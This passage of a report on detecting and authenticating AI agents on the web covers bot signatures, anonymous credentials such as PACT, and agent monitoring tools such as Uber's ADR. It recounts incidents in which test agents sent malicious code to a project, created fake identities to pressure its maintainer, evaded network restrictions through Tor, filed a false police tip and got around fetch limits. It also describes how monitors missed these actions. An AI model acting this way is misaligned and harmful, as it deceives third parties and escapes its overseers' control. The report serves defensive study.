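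Suppose a platform signs 40,000 of a site's daily sessions, and attackers use 200 of them to try stolen passwords. The site lets in all 200 attacks if it trusts the platform, but turns away 39,800 legitimate sessions if it blocks it. Limiting the platform's total requests has the same weakness, because it would slow down every customer to stop a few attackers.

To treat customers separately, the site needs to know which requests come from the same account. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can now use a Hashed User ID to act against one account behind a shared agent. The hash lets a site recognise a returning account without learning its name. If four accounts were responsible for the 200 attacks, the site could block those four without affecting other customers.

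The identifier's usefulness depends on how well the platform controls new accounts. An attacker who could easily open 200 accounts would use each one once, and the site would block each account only after it had been used. The platform can make this harder by charging money, checking payment cards, and watching for customers who open many accounts, but it has little reason to take these steps unless sites threaten to stop trusting its signature. The identifier also wouldn't help against a hijacked agent, because the account would belong to an honest customer with a good record.

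Rijo reports that a new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but doesn't name its members. Such work would go beyond Web Bot Auth, whose charter excludes authenticating the end user. Cloudflare also presents the problem as needing collaboration.

### Who decides which keys to trust

Anyone can publish a key, so each site has to decide which key holders get better treatment. On the million-session site, 90% of benign agent sessions might come from a few large platforms that are easy to vet. If the other 20,000 sessions come from 400 small operators with 50 sessions each, vetting one operator would prevent at most 48 false alarms a day. Few sites would vet all 400, so most would probably rely on a list that someone else maintains.

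The most prominent list is Cloudflare's. Cloudflare requires Verified bots to identify themselves honestly, through a signature, a published address list with a stable name, or a lookup of the domain behind their address. They must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to a reasonable rate of requests. Cloudflare does not challenge them. It merged signed agents into this category on 1 July 2026, so platforms that act for many users now have the same status as search crawlers.

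Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (October 2026) acknowledges that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. Cloudflare now checks continuously whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them they have made too many requests. These checks are sensible for crawlers, but they would not catch many fraudulent agents. For example, a thief who used a signed agent to log in to one stolen account an hour could pass both.

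Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects to how operators get on Cloudflare's list. They have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and if a bot's traffic drops off, Cloudflare removes it until the traffic returns. The article accepts this as quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers but calls it gatekeeping for the wider web. A new agent needs traffic to get listed, but may have trouble getting any while sites refuse it. The threshold is a reasonable precaution against fraudsters who create new identities, but it also excludes small, honest operators.

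Cloudflare can also remove a company from its verified list. According to thenote.app, a site that summarises articles, it did this to Perplexity. A removal can affect an agent on a large part of the web.

Cloudflare has several interests in the outcome, since it employs one of the draft's two authors, sells bot protection and runs a remote browser that signs its own requests. This doesn't show that it has treated competitors unfairly. When Lee described the programme in 2025, Cloudflare's remote browser did not qualify as a verified bot, although a Cloudflare service that used it did. But an operator whose application fails may find it hard to tell whether Cloudflare rejected it for security or commercial reasons.

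Browserbase, which signs for its customers, compares a signature to a passport because its usefulness depends on how many places accept it. The company has been negotiating acceptance with Cloudflare and other bot-protection companies. Smaller platforms may not have the staff or influence to do the same.

The IETF group's charter commits the group to considering the burden on bots and websites and to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". The protocol does not require a central list, since any site can fetch a directory and check a signature. Meunier and Major mention a proposed format for registries that list the addresses of key directories. If several organisations published such registries, a site could choose among them, and an operator refused by one could apply to another. But a site that trusted every agent on any of the lists would rely on the least careful organisation to keep fraudsters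 out.

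## Anonymous credentials and delegated authority

Platforms that sign requests for thousands of customers want sites to recognise them, but a person who runs an assistant on her own laptop may not want this, because sites could track her by her personal key. To avoid this, she could use an anonymous credential, a cryptographic token that proves one fact about its holder, such as having a paid subscription, without revealing who the holder is. A site could use such credentials to limit how much each visitor does without working out whether the visitor is a person or a program. Banks and clinics have to know their customers, so they instead need a credential that names the agent, the person it acts for and what it may do.

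### Why signatures suit platforms

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) separates two kinds of traffic. Search engines and cloud platforms send huge numbers of requests, expect little privacy, and get more reliable access by identifying themselves. The second kind comes from many sources that each send few requests, such as people, researchers, assistants that work for one person, and scrapers that hide behind home connections.

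A signature helps a site only if the site can build a record of the signer's behaviour. A platform with 40,000 sessions a day has a useful record within hours, but a person who visits a shop twice a year never does. By signing, she would give up her privacy and gain almost nothing. But Cloudflare expects that if sites can't judge such visitors, many will require an account before showing anything.

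### Testing the trilemma

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. "Log in with" buttons make visitors accountable but tell a third party which sites they visit. A system that was both anonymous and accountable would probably need rules and someone to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used example.

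*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites John Douceur's 2002 proof that, without a logically central authority, one party can always pose as many. Nobody can hold visitors individually accountable if anyone can freely create new identities.

The trilemma is a fair description of current systems but too strong as a general rule. Douceur's result rules out a system with no authority, but "decentralised" can also mean that many independent organisations vouch for people and each site chooses which ones to trust. Similarly, "accountable" can mean that a visitor who misbehaves loses access, even if nobody learns who they are. With these weaker meanings, a system can have a good deal of all three properties. Cloudflare is itself trying to build such a system and calls decentralisation mandatory.

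### Privacy Pass step by step

*Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) traces anonymous credentials to the cryptographer David Chaum, who worked on them in the 1980s. Researchers designed the best-known modern version, Privacy Pass, in 2018 to spare users of Tor, a network that hides addresses, from endless puzzles. Cloudflare's network now handles billions of its tokens a day, mostly for privacy relay services. It works as follows:

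1. A site answers a browser's request with a challenge that lists the issuers whose tokens it accepts.
2. The browser satisfies an attester, which checks some fact, for example that the user solved a puzzle or has a genuine device.
3. The browser picks a random value, disguises it and sends the disguised value to an issuer that trusts the attester.
4. The issuer signs the disguised value without learning the original. This is a blind signature.
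5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original value. The value and signature together form the token.
6. The browser sends the token to the site, which checks it with the issuer's public key and refuses any token it has already received.

The issuer can't recognise its own signature because it never receives the original value or the finished signature, as a toy example shows. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The browser picks the value 5 and the disguise 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and returns 28. The browser divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is the signature on 5. The site computes 14³, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

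The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the site saw only 5 and 14. A browser that picked the value 8 and the disguise 14 would also have sent the issuer 7, so the issuer and the site could not tell whose token this was even if they combined their records. Real keys have hundreds of digits. The method doesn't hide the visitor's network address, cookies or the timing of requests, any of which might still identify her.

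Cloudflare lists several weaknesses of anonymous tokens. If a browser has 100 tokens and its owner starts to abuse a site after using the first, the site cannot cancel the other 99. Sites also can't tell an issuer that its tokens came from abusers, because nobody can trace the tokens. Each visit uses up a token, so browsers must keep asking for more.

### Credentials with an allowance

Two newer designs reduce the need for fresh tokens. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun and Wood, 2025) describes a credential that the holder can show up to a fixed number of times, and nobody can link one showing to another. *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential that contains credits. The holder spends some and receives the rest back as a new, unlinkable token.

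Suppose a visitor has 100 credits and a search uses 10. After one search, the site returns a token worth 90, but it can't tell whether the next visitor with enough credits is the same person. If the visitor's requests look abusive, the site can refuse to return the remaining credits, which IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes as a way to end a session at once. A group also can't use one credential at the same moment, because each use requires the token returned after the last one.

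Schlesinger, who works at Google, reported in slides for an IETF meeting that Cloudflare and Google were exploring these tokens to limit AI agents' request rates.

### PACT

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would develop Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains the design. A rate limit works only if it applies to something scarce, because an attacker could otherwise create a new identity each time the old one reached its limit. Apple's version of Privacy Pass relies on the scarcity of Apple's hardware. PACT would accept other scarce resources, such as a paid subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing.

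A customer who pays for a VPN, a service that hides her network address, might use PACT like this:

1. The VPN company acts as an Anchor, an organisation that vouches for its users. It gives her browser a few Endorsements, which are tokens of the Privacy Pass kind.
2. She visits a shop for the first time. The shop, or a company that works for it, acts as the Moderator, which chooses the Anchors to trust and sets the limits.
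3. Her browser spends one Endorsement. It proves that the Endorsement came from one of the trusted Anchors without revealing which.
4. The Moderator gives her a Credential with a starting allowance, and will not accept the same Endorsement again.
5. On later visits, the browser presents the Credential. The Moderator learns only whether the allowance is large enough for the request, and can raise it, lower it or refuse to renew the Credential.

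The browser hides the Anchor because a list of someone's subscriptions could identify them. This gives no protection if a Moderator trusts only one Anchor, as Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) note in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, the main technical draft behind PACT.

An agent can carry its user's Credential. The site can't tell from the Credential whether the agent or the user is visiting, and the user loses access if the agent behaves badly. The clinic would reduce the allowance of the patient whose agent reserved a dozen appointments, even though it never learned her name from the Credential. An agent company could instead act as an Anchor for its own agents, and sites could decide whether to accept that Anchor. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) applies the same architecture to bots that have no reason to reveal their operator.

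*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT was not live at the end of July, and on 31 October Porcelli still listed it as only announced. The two MoLE drafts are individual proposals that no IETF working group has adopted, and the architecture draft expires on 7 January 2027 unless renewed. The IETF has created a mailing list for discussing the drafts.

### What a cap does to an attacker

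These schemes limit how much any visitor can do instead of trying to determine whether the visitor is a machine. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that a malicious user who holds *E* Endorsements and can make *X* requests before the Moderator withdraws a Credential can make at most *X* × *E* requests.

Suppose a thief wants to test a million stolen passwords at a shop that allows each new Credential 20 login attempts. With 500 Endorsements, the thief can make 10,000 attempts, or 1% of the list. Testing the whole list would take 50,000 Endorsements. If one password in 1,000 opens an account and each account is worth $10, then 20 attempts earn an average of 20 cents. The attack loses money if an Endorsement costs more than that. If the shop cuts off each Credential after five failed logins, the break-even price falls to 5 cents.

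On the busier version of the million-session site, the automation detector flagged 190,000 benign agent sessions a day. A cap of 20 login attempts would stop only the sessions that made more than 20. An agent that needs two attempts to log in for a customer would get through as easily as the customer.

The cap still depends on detection, because *X* is smaller when the Moderator notices abuse sooner. A site that never notices gives every thief the full allowance, though the cap still limits the loss. A cap also does little against attacks that need few requests, such as a thief logging in once to a bank account with the right password.

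Hiding the Anchor also forces the Moderator to give all new Credentials the same allowance, because it can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor. Mozilla says that in practice this allowance has to be set for the weakest Anchor. In the example, a single trusted Anchor whose Endorsements sell for 10 cents makes the attack profitable again, however strict the other Anchors are. The shop would have to drop that Anchor or cut everyone's allowance to ten attempts or fewer.

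Mozilla proposes that browsers submit encrypted reports to identify weak Anchors. Moderators could combine these into a score for each Anchor without seeing any one visitor's report. The July draft has only a placeholder for this part. Until this system exists, a shop might notice rising abuse without knowing which Anchor to drop.

### A cap based on identity documents

Porcelli objects that an account or phone number costs an attacker no more than it costs an honest user, and would use state identity documents instead. EU law requires every member state to provide residents with a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The identity data in the wallet must be unique to each person within that state.

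In Porcelli's scheme, the wallet proves to an issuer that it holds valid identity data, without revealing a name or date of birth, and gives the issuer a pseudonym. The issuer signs *k* blind tokens for that pseudonym. The tokens last for a fixed period, such as a month. The browser spends one token to open a session on a site. The site learns nothing about the person from the token except which issuer signed it. A person may let a program spend her tokens, and the site can't tell the difference. Porcelli accepts this because the program has no more identities than she does.

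If a site accepts several issuers, the number of sessions *N* that one person can open there in a period is at most the sum of their quotas:

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + …

If a person gets *N* tokens a month, each token opens a session of *T* hours, and the site allows *R* pages an hour, the person can fetch at most *N* × *R* × *T* pages a month. With two issuers that each give 30 tokens a month, one-hour sessions and 100 pages an hour, the limit is 6,000 pages a month. To copy a million pages in a month, a company would need the tokens of 167 people.

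The limit holds only if every issuer is honest and each person has one pseudonym per issuer. Current wallet designs do not meet the second condition, since they let users hold several pseudonyms and delete old ones. One person could get another 30 tokens with each new pseudonym, so one determined user could replace the 167. A site can end a session, but it also can't ban someone for the rest of the month, because it won't recognise the same person when she spends another token.

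### Naming the agent and its principal

A clinic can't let an anonymous visitor open a patient's records, however small the allowance. Agents often act under their users' identities, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The service then records the agent's actions as the user's. A company laptop does the same when a coding agent runs under an employee's account.

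South recommends delegated authority instead. The user keeps her own login, and the agent receives a separate credential that names both of them. The existing standard for this, OAuth, already lets people give one app limited access to their data in another. A credential for the patient's agent might contain:

| Part | Example | What the clinic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The clinic's login service | Who checked the patient's consent |
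| Subject | Patient 4821 | The principal, for whom the agent acts |
| Actor | Scheduling assistant, copy 17 | Which agent is making the request |
| Scope | Book one appointment | What the agent may do |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | When the permission ends |

The clinic's software would refuse the agent's second booking without needing a baseline, and it could not mistake the extra bookings for fraud by the patient. When permissions are too broad to decide a case, the credential still gives the clinic a trusted label for keeping separate baselines, so it can compare the assistant with its own past behaviour and the patient with hers.

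Few organisations treat agents as independent identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 21.9%. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If ten agents share one key, the log can't show which of them copied a file.

Delegation becomes harder when agents pass tasks to other agents. Suppose the patient's assistant passes the booking to a specialist agent, which asks a third company's agent to check the calendar. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it, so the calendar agent might be allowed to read free times but not to book. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but can't verify a longer chain. They rated only one of the ten standards and guidelines they assessed as ready for use, and it identifies a running program but doesn't specify what the program may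 do.

South also expects users to face thousands of permission requests and approve them by reflex. Granting broad permission in advance avoids the requests but gives a hijacked agent more authority to misuse. One existing protocol lets an agent ask for approval on the user's phone and continue with other work while it waits. Otsuka and colleagues think even this protocol can't keep up with autonomous agents.

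Browsing agents can also bypass delegated credentials. If an agent uses a clinic's ordinary web pages in a patient's logged-in browser, the clinic sees only the patient's session. A malicious agent with the patient's password could do the same. Unless the clinic refuses all such sessions, including the patient's own, it has to go back to judging the visitor's device and behaviour.

### Rented identities

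An attacker who can't create identities can rent them. Porcelli describes Idena, a project that gave accounts to people who passed live tests. Its members formed hidden pools, and most of the organisers used the members' keys, either paying for them or giving nothing in return. In May 2022, 23 entities controlled roughly 40% or more of the accounts. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include getting past login checks.

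At $25 each, rented identities would be too expensive for the password thief, who can't pay more than 20 cents, but someone who expects to empty a bank account could easily afford them. The price might also fall, because handing over a spare token takes less effort than solving a CAPTCHA, and by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand.

Porcelli accepts that the scheme adds a cost to renting but does not prevent it. Some researchers have designed tokens that reveal their owner if used too many times, or that let a buyer steal the seller's secret. Nobody has added either design to Privacy Pass.

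The article *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that people will farm PACT's tokens, and that the obvious remedy is to require hardware attestation for each device. That remedy would bring back the problem PACT is meant to avoid. Google proposed such a system, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. Mozilla says the system would have let the attesting company decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and let sites decide which browsers to admit, which could have made it almost impossible to launch a new browser.

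### People without the right credential

Porcelli's scheme excludes people who live outside the EU and people without a suitable phone. It also lets a state stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity data. A PACT site that trusted only paid subscriptions would exclude people who can't afford a subscription.

Requiring a credential could affect more people than a detector's mistakes do. On the million-session site, a detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of human sessions affects 3,950 a day. If 5% of human sessions came from people without a credential, requiring one would turn away 39,500 a day.

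Mozilla answers that a visitor without an Endorsement could still solve a puzzle or create an account, as now. But some agents already pass every puzzle that Fayolle and colleagues tried, so attackers would use these options too. A site could give visitors who use them a smaller allowance, but the honest people among them would get worse service. Removing the options would shut those people out.

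### Pressure for more proofs

Cloudflare admits that systems for proving facts can end up requiring them. A token that means "solved a puzzle" today could later mean "owns an approved phone" or "has a Google account". Cloudflare proposes testing whether any new method still lets anyone, anywhere, build their own device or browser and use it to reach the web. It says developers should stop if approval by certain manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

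The IETF draft *MoLE Protocols* (2026) defines two kinds of Endorsement, and according to Porcelli one of them can prove that the user holds a valid digital identity document. A Moderator could therefore switch from accepting subscriptions to requiring government documents without a new protocol.

Refusing to build anonymous credentials would not remove that pressure, because sites are already asking for identity in worse ways. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require age checks, in which one provider served over 60% of the sites that verify visitors. The provider often collected face photos, government documents and the name of the site being visited. An anonymous proof would give sites far less information. Cloudflare wants browsers to be able to limit abusive requests for proofs, but that would leave much of the decision to Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which make browsers and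 are also developing PACT.

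## Judging agents by what they do

A detector has to look at what an agent does to tell harmful agents from harmless ones. A site can learn from a signature or credential whose agent is visiting and what its user allows, but not whether the agent is following hidden text on a web page or is about to do something its user never asked for. An agent with no signature or credential may still be harmless, like a student's project that checks bus times.

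### Two incidents and how people noticed them

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using agents based on seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had disabled the model developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

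Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it sent malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent was misbehaving, because AISI only wanted it to solve the challenge.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, which the agent had used to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. If the agent had connected to GitHub directly, its traffic would have resembled the tool downloads that AISI had allowed and might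 not have triggered the alert. AISI (2026) says it has since improved its monitoring.

The second incident took much longer to discover. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

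Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it marked as spam in their records (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026)). The police called the delay "unacceptable". A traffic monitor had little reason to raise an alarm over one completed form on a public website.

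Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

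Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of what agents did in security tests. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts the search had left out. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

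### Measuring harm instead of automation

A detector can track actions that serve an attacker's goals instead of how a visitor types or clicks. It might count the accounts a visitor tries, the records it copies or the money it moves. A password thief has to try many accounts, whether or not they use an agent, while an agent paying its owner's bill needs only one.

On the busier version of the million-session site, the automation detector had a precision of 4.7%. Suppose the site instead flags any visitor that tries to log in to more than three accounts. If this catches 80% of the 10,000 malicious sessions and 0.05% of the 990,000 benign ones, such as a bookkeeper's agent that works for several clients, it flags 8,000 attacks and 495 benign sessions, a precision of 94%. Precision no longer depends much on the number of agents on the site, provided they log in to no more accounts than their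 users would.

An attacker can respond by trying one account per session. The site then has to add up attempts across sessions, using something that is hard to replace, such as the account identifier that a signing platform provides. Neither counting attempts nor capping requests stops a thief who already has the right password. Some measures of harm also come too late, because a bank that waits to see money leave an account has already lost it. Banks can instead hold an unusual transfer until the customer confirms it.

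*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* gives some evidence, from a simulated company, that measuring how much data is taken helps detect attacks. Some attacks copied whole database tables or caused bursts of data traffic between sites. Each appeared in only one log, and every detector that kept false alarms manageable missed them. The study added baselines for how many rows each account reads from each table at each hour of the day, and for the volume of each data transfer. These found 29 of the 39 attacks without adding false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour flagged nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 traffic bursts. The new baselines were added after the missed attacks were known, so they may do worse on attacks nobody has planned for.

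This kind of detector would have missed the false police tip, because the model submitted one form, as a real witness would. The harm came from the tip being untrue.

### Decoys that no task needs

Security teams also plant decoys that no legitimate user has any reason to touch, such as a file of fake passwords, a customer record for someone who doesn't exist, or an account that nobody owns. Decoys don't depend on a baseline of normal behavior, so a change in the mix of people and agents does not weaken them.

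Suppose a clinic's database holds *N* records, *d* of them decoys in random places, and a thief copies *n* records at random. The chance of copying at least one decoy is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*

With 50,000 records and 50 decoys, a thief who copies 1,000 records has a 64% chance of hitting a decoy, and one who copies 5,000 almost always hits one. A thief who wants one particular patient's record has only a 0.1% chance. An ordinary patient's agent opens only that patient's record and never raises an alarm.

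Agents make it harder to choose decoys that no legitimate user would touch. Some of the agents that Wang and colleagues studied appeared to read a page's underlying code, so a link invisible to people could trap a benign agent. The coding agent that copied every password in a Mac's password store to get the one it needed would also have copied any decoy there. The decoy would have set off an alarm worth investigating, but no attacker was involved.

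A capable malicious agent might also look for traps. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed a cybersecurity director who expected an AI trying to compromise an institution to first find the security monitoring tools, which the director called "digital landmines". The director expected it to then use only approved software. A decoy that looks like any other patient record should be harder to find than a monitoring program, but an agent that takes only what it needs may never encounter the decoy.

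### Checking actions against the task and the permissions

A third method compares an agent's actions with what its user asked for. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work. The agent then reads the keys that give access to other computers and sends a request to a website. A developer's agent might have good reasons to do either during other work, but neither helps to summarise a ticket. This method suits detecting agents hijacked by hidden text, because the text changes what the agent does without changing the user's request.

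Permission checks, such as the clinic's limit of one appointment, work best when the permission is narrow.

Both checks depend on how good the instructions are, as the two incidents show. Anthropic had asked Haiku to make up tasks on web pages and perform them, and filling in a form fitted that description. Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that applied the instructions literally could therefore have approved the tip, though one that also checked whether a false witness statement was destructive might have stopped it.

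Mythos 5's task was to hack, so a monitor that checked only whether hacking fitted the task would have approved its attack. To catch the attack, the monitor would also have needed a list of the machines in the test. AISI had not specifically told the agent to leave the wider internet alone or to avoid deceiving people.

A website usually can't check the task, because it never receives the user's instructions. The agent's provider can, and so can a company that runs agents on its own computers.

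### ADR, a detector for company agents

The most detailed published account of such monitoring comes from Uber. Li and colleagues built ADR, short for Agentic AI Detection and Response, to watch agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. Ordinary endpoint detection records that an agent wrote a file, but not what the user had asked for. ADR works as follows:

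1. Once an hour, a program on each laptop reads the records that Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store there. It reconstructs each session, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, the tools it used and their results.
2. A fast language model dismisses sessions that are clearly harmless and passes on the rest.
3. A second, slower model investigates. It can read a tool's source code, look up known methods of attack and check the company's security policies.
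4. Sessions that still look suspicious go to a human analyst.

Before deployment, another set of agents generates attacks and tries them in an isolated environment. The agents score each attack by how far it gets, how natural it looks and how much damage it could do. They create new variants of the best ones, and the system adds what it learns from them to the second model's reference material.

Li and colleagues tested ADR on their own benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, and on 38 malicious and 55 benign tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They compared ADR with three existing detectors.

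| Detector | Own benchmark: attacks caught (of 42) | Own benchmark: false alarms (of 260) | AgentDojo: attacks caught (of 38) | AgentDojo: false alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did much better than the others on the first benchmark, but its designers built that benchmark from Uber's experience, which probably favours their system. ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Uber's staff run more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so that rate would produce over 100 false alarms daily.

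ADR caught every attack in some categories of the first benchmark, but only one of the five in which an agent misused its permissions. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the misses matter because identity and permission checks also fail to catch an agent that uses its permissions for the wrong reason. Removing ADR's access to the company's policies barely changed its results, possibly because most attacks in the benchmark broke obvious security rules.

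The fast first model was supposed to send any doubtful task to a slower one. When the researchers removed the first model and sent every task to the slower one, the detection rate rose from 67% to about 81%, with two false alarms and 29% higher costs. The first model had therefore dismissed attacks that the second could have caught. Uber kept the first model because it handled about 41% of the tasks cheaply. At the benchmark's average of 2.4 cents a task, 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240.

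Uber ran ADR for over ten months on more than 7,200 machines. Of the alerts that reached analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% came mainly from Uber's own security testers, and 49% were false alarms. Many false alarms came from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large codebase. The share of false alarms is far lower than the 94% of AI-related alerts that Fishbein classed as noise, but the comparison is loose because ADR's analysts see only the alerts left after two models have filtered them. Li and colleagues do not report the number of alerts, so readers can't calculate the false positive rate. The detection rate is also unknown because Uber can't count the attacks it missed.

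Most of the real problems ADR reported were exposed passwords and similar secrets, which had often already left the company by then. Uber therefore added a filter that scans each request before it reaches the agent. Without using a language model, it looks for known password formats and for strings random enough to be keys. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real (97.2% precision). Such a filter works only for harm with a recognisable pattern. To test ADR on a more complex attack, the team reproduced a known one, in which an email created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When an agent read the ticket, it collected login details and sent them out. ADR detected several of the steps.

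The method also requires a company to read its employees' requests to their agents. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, removes secrets where it can and gives access only to security staff. An online shop could not ask its customers for similar access to their requests.

### Separate baselines for people and services

A company can also compare an agent with its own past behavior. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests this in its simulated company, with 200 people, 23 automated services and about 415,000 events a day. The detector learns a separate baseline for each person, device, service, job and container (an isolated environment for running a program). The study's "non-human identities" are services and jobs, whose work is more regular than an AI agent's, so the results probably overstate how well the method would work on AI agents.

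Even there, separate baselines were not enough on their own. They detected 56% of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, they detected 7%.

Combining weak signals worked much better. Each person, device or service has a risk score *r*, and each new signal of weight *w* raises it to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signals of weight 0.5 would raise a risk score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, past the threshold of 0.7. A signal's weight shrinks as its rule fires more often, so a rule that fires 90 times a day keeps only a tenth of its weight. The detector also passes part of the risk to linked entities, so a strange login on a laptop raises its owner's score too. With these methods and rules tuned to the company, the detector found 71% of the attacks at ten false alarms a day.

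This weighting suits companies with many agents, because a rule that agents trigger all day loses influence without anyone writing an exclusion. But it also makes attacks easier to miss. In the simulation, a program's first appearance on a machine was a useful warning sign until staff installed 300 harmless new programs a day. Detection of new malicious programs then fell from 70% to 5%. Coding agents that write and run new scripts could have a similar effect.

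The best detector for attacks involving people found 81% of them, and the best for non-human identities found 58%. These were different detectors, each with its own threshold, and the first raised about 14,000 false alarms a day overall, so the gap is only weak evidence that services are harder to monitor. Tuning the rules helped mostly with attack types that already existed. The combined detector found 97% of those, but only 30% of the types written later.

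Results were worse on real data, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The baselines flagged 32,000 new user-machine combinations a day because people constantly log in to machines they haven't used before. At 100 false alarms a day, the study's detectors found the laboratory's simulated attackers only once. The study's simulation also contains about 35 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company has, so a larger share of its alerts are correct than would be at a real company.

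### Why an agent's past is a poor guide

It is harder to set a baseline for an AI agent than for a backup job, because a language model can respond to the same request in different ways. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions. Some of that variation came from the set-up, since AISI used two simulated networks and some runs had faulty instructions. But a company that had watched only a few of the other 34 runs would have had no warning.

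Harmless variation can also cause false alarms. Suppose a company's agent has 20 unusual but harmless habits, such as downloading a missing program, and each appears in 1% of its tasks. After 50 tasks, the chance that a particular habit has not yet appeared is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 12 of the 20 are still new to the detector. If it flags anything new, it will raise a false alarm on about 11% of the next tasks. After 500 tasks, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

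An agent that does ten tasks a day needs 50 days to produce that much history. If the provider replaces the model every two months, the company gets good detection for about ten days and then has to start again. It could keep the old baseline, but the new model may behave differently and may do harmful things that the old one never did. A company could collect data faster by combining the records of everyone who uses the same version of an agent, but a shared baseline allows a wider range of behavior.

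Li and colleagues handle changes in their own detector by keeping the versions of its prompts and models fixed and repeating their tests before any update. A company can do the same with the agents it runs, and try a new version on a small group first. Websites can't, because they don't control which version of an agent a visitor uses.

Task checks are less affected by these changes because they compare an action with the request in the same session. Counting accounts and planting decoys don't depend on the agent's habits either. These methods should keep working when a new model arrives, although a more thorough agent might touch more records and need a higher limit.

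### Risk and trust

A site that can't learn an agent's habits can still record whether the agent's past visits caused trouble. Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare propose judging visitors partly by trust built up over time. Their proposal separates two things that a single bot score combines: the risk of what the visitor is doing now, such as changing a delivery address, and the trust it has earned through its record.

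A detector can combine a visitor's history with its behavior using the odds calculation used for fraud scores. Suppose one session in 100 from new visitors is malicious, but only one in 10,000 from accounts with long, clean records. If a visitor then does something 50 times as common in malicious sessions as in benign ones, the chance that the session is malicious rises to about 34% for a new visitor and 0.5% for an account with a long, clean record.

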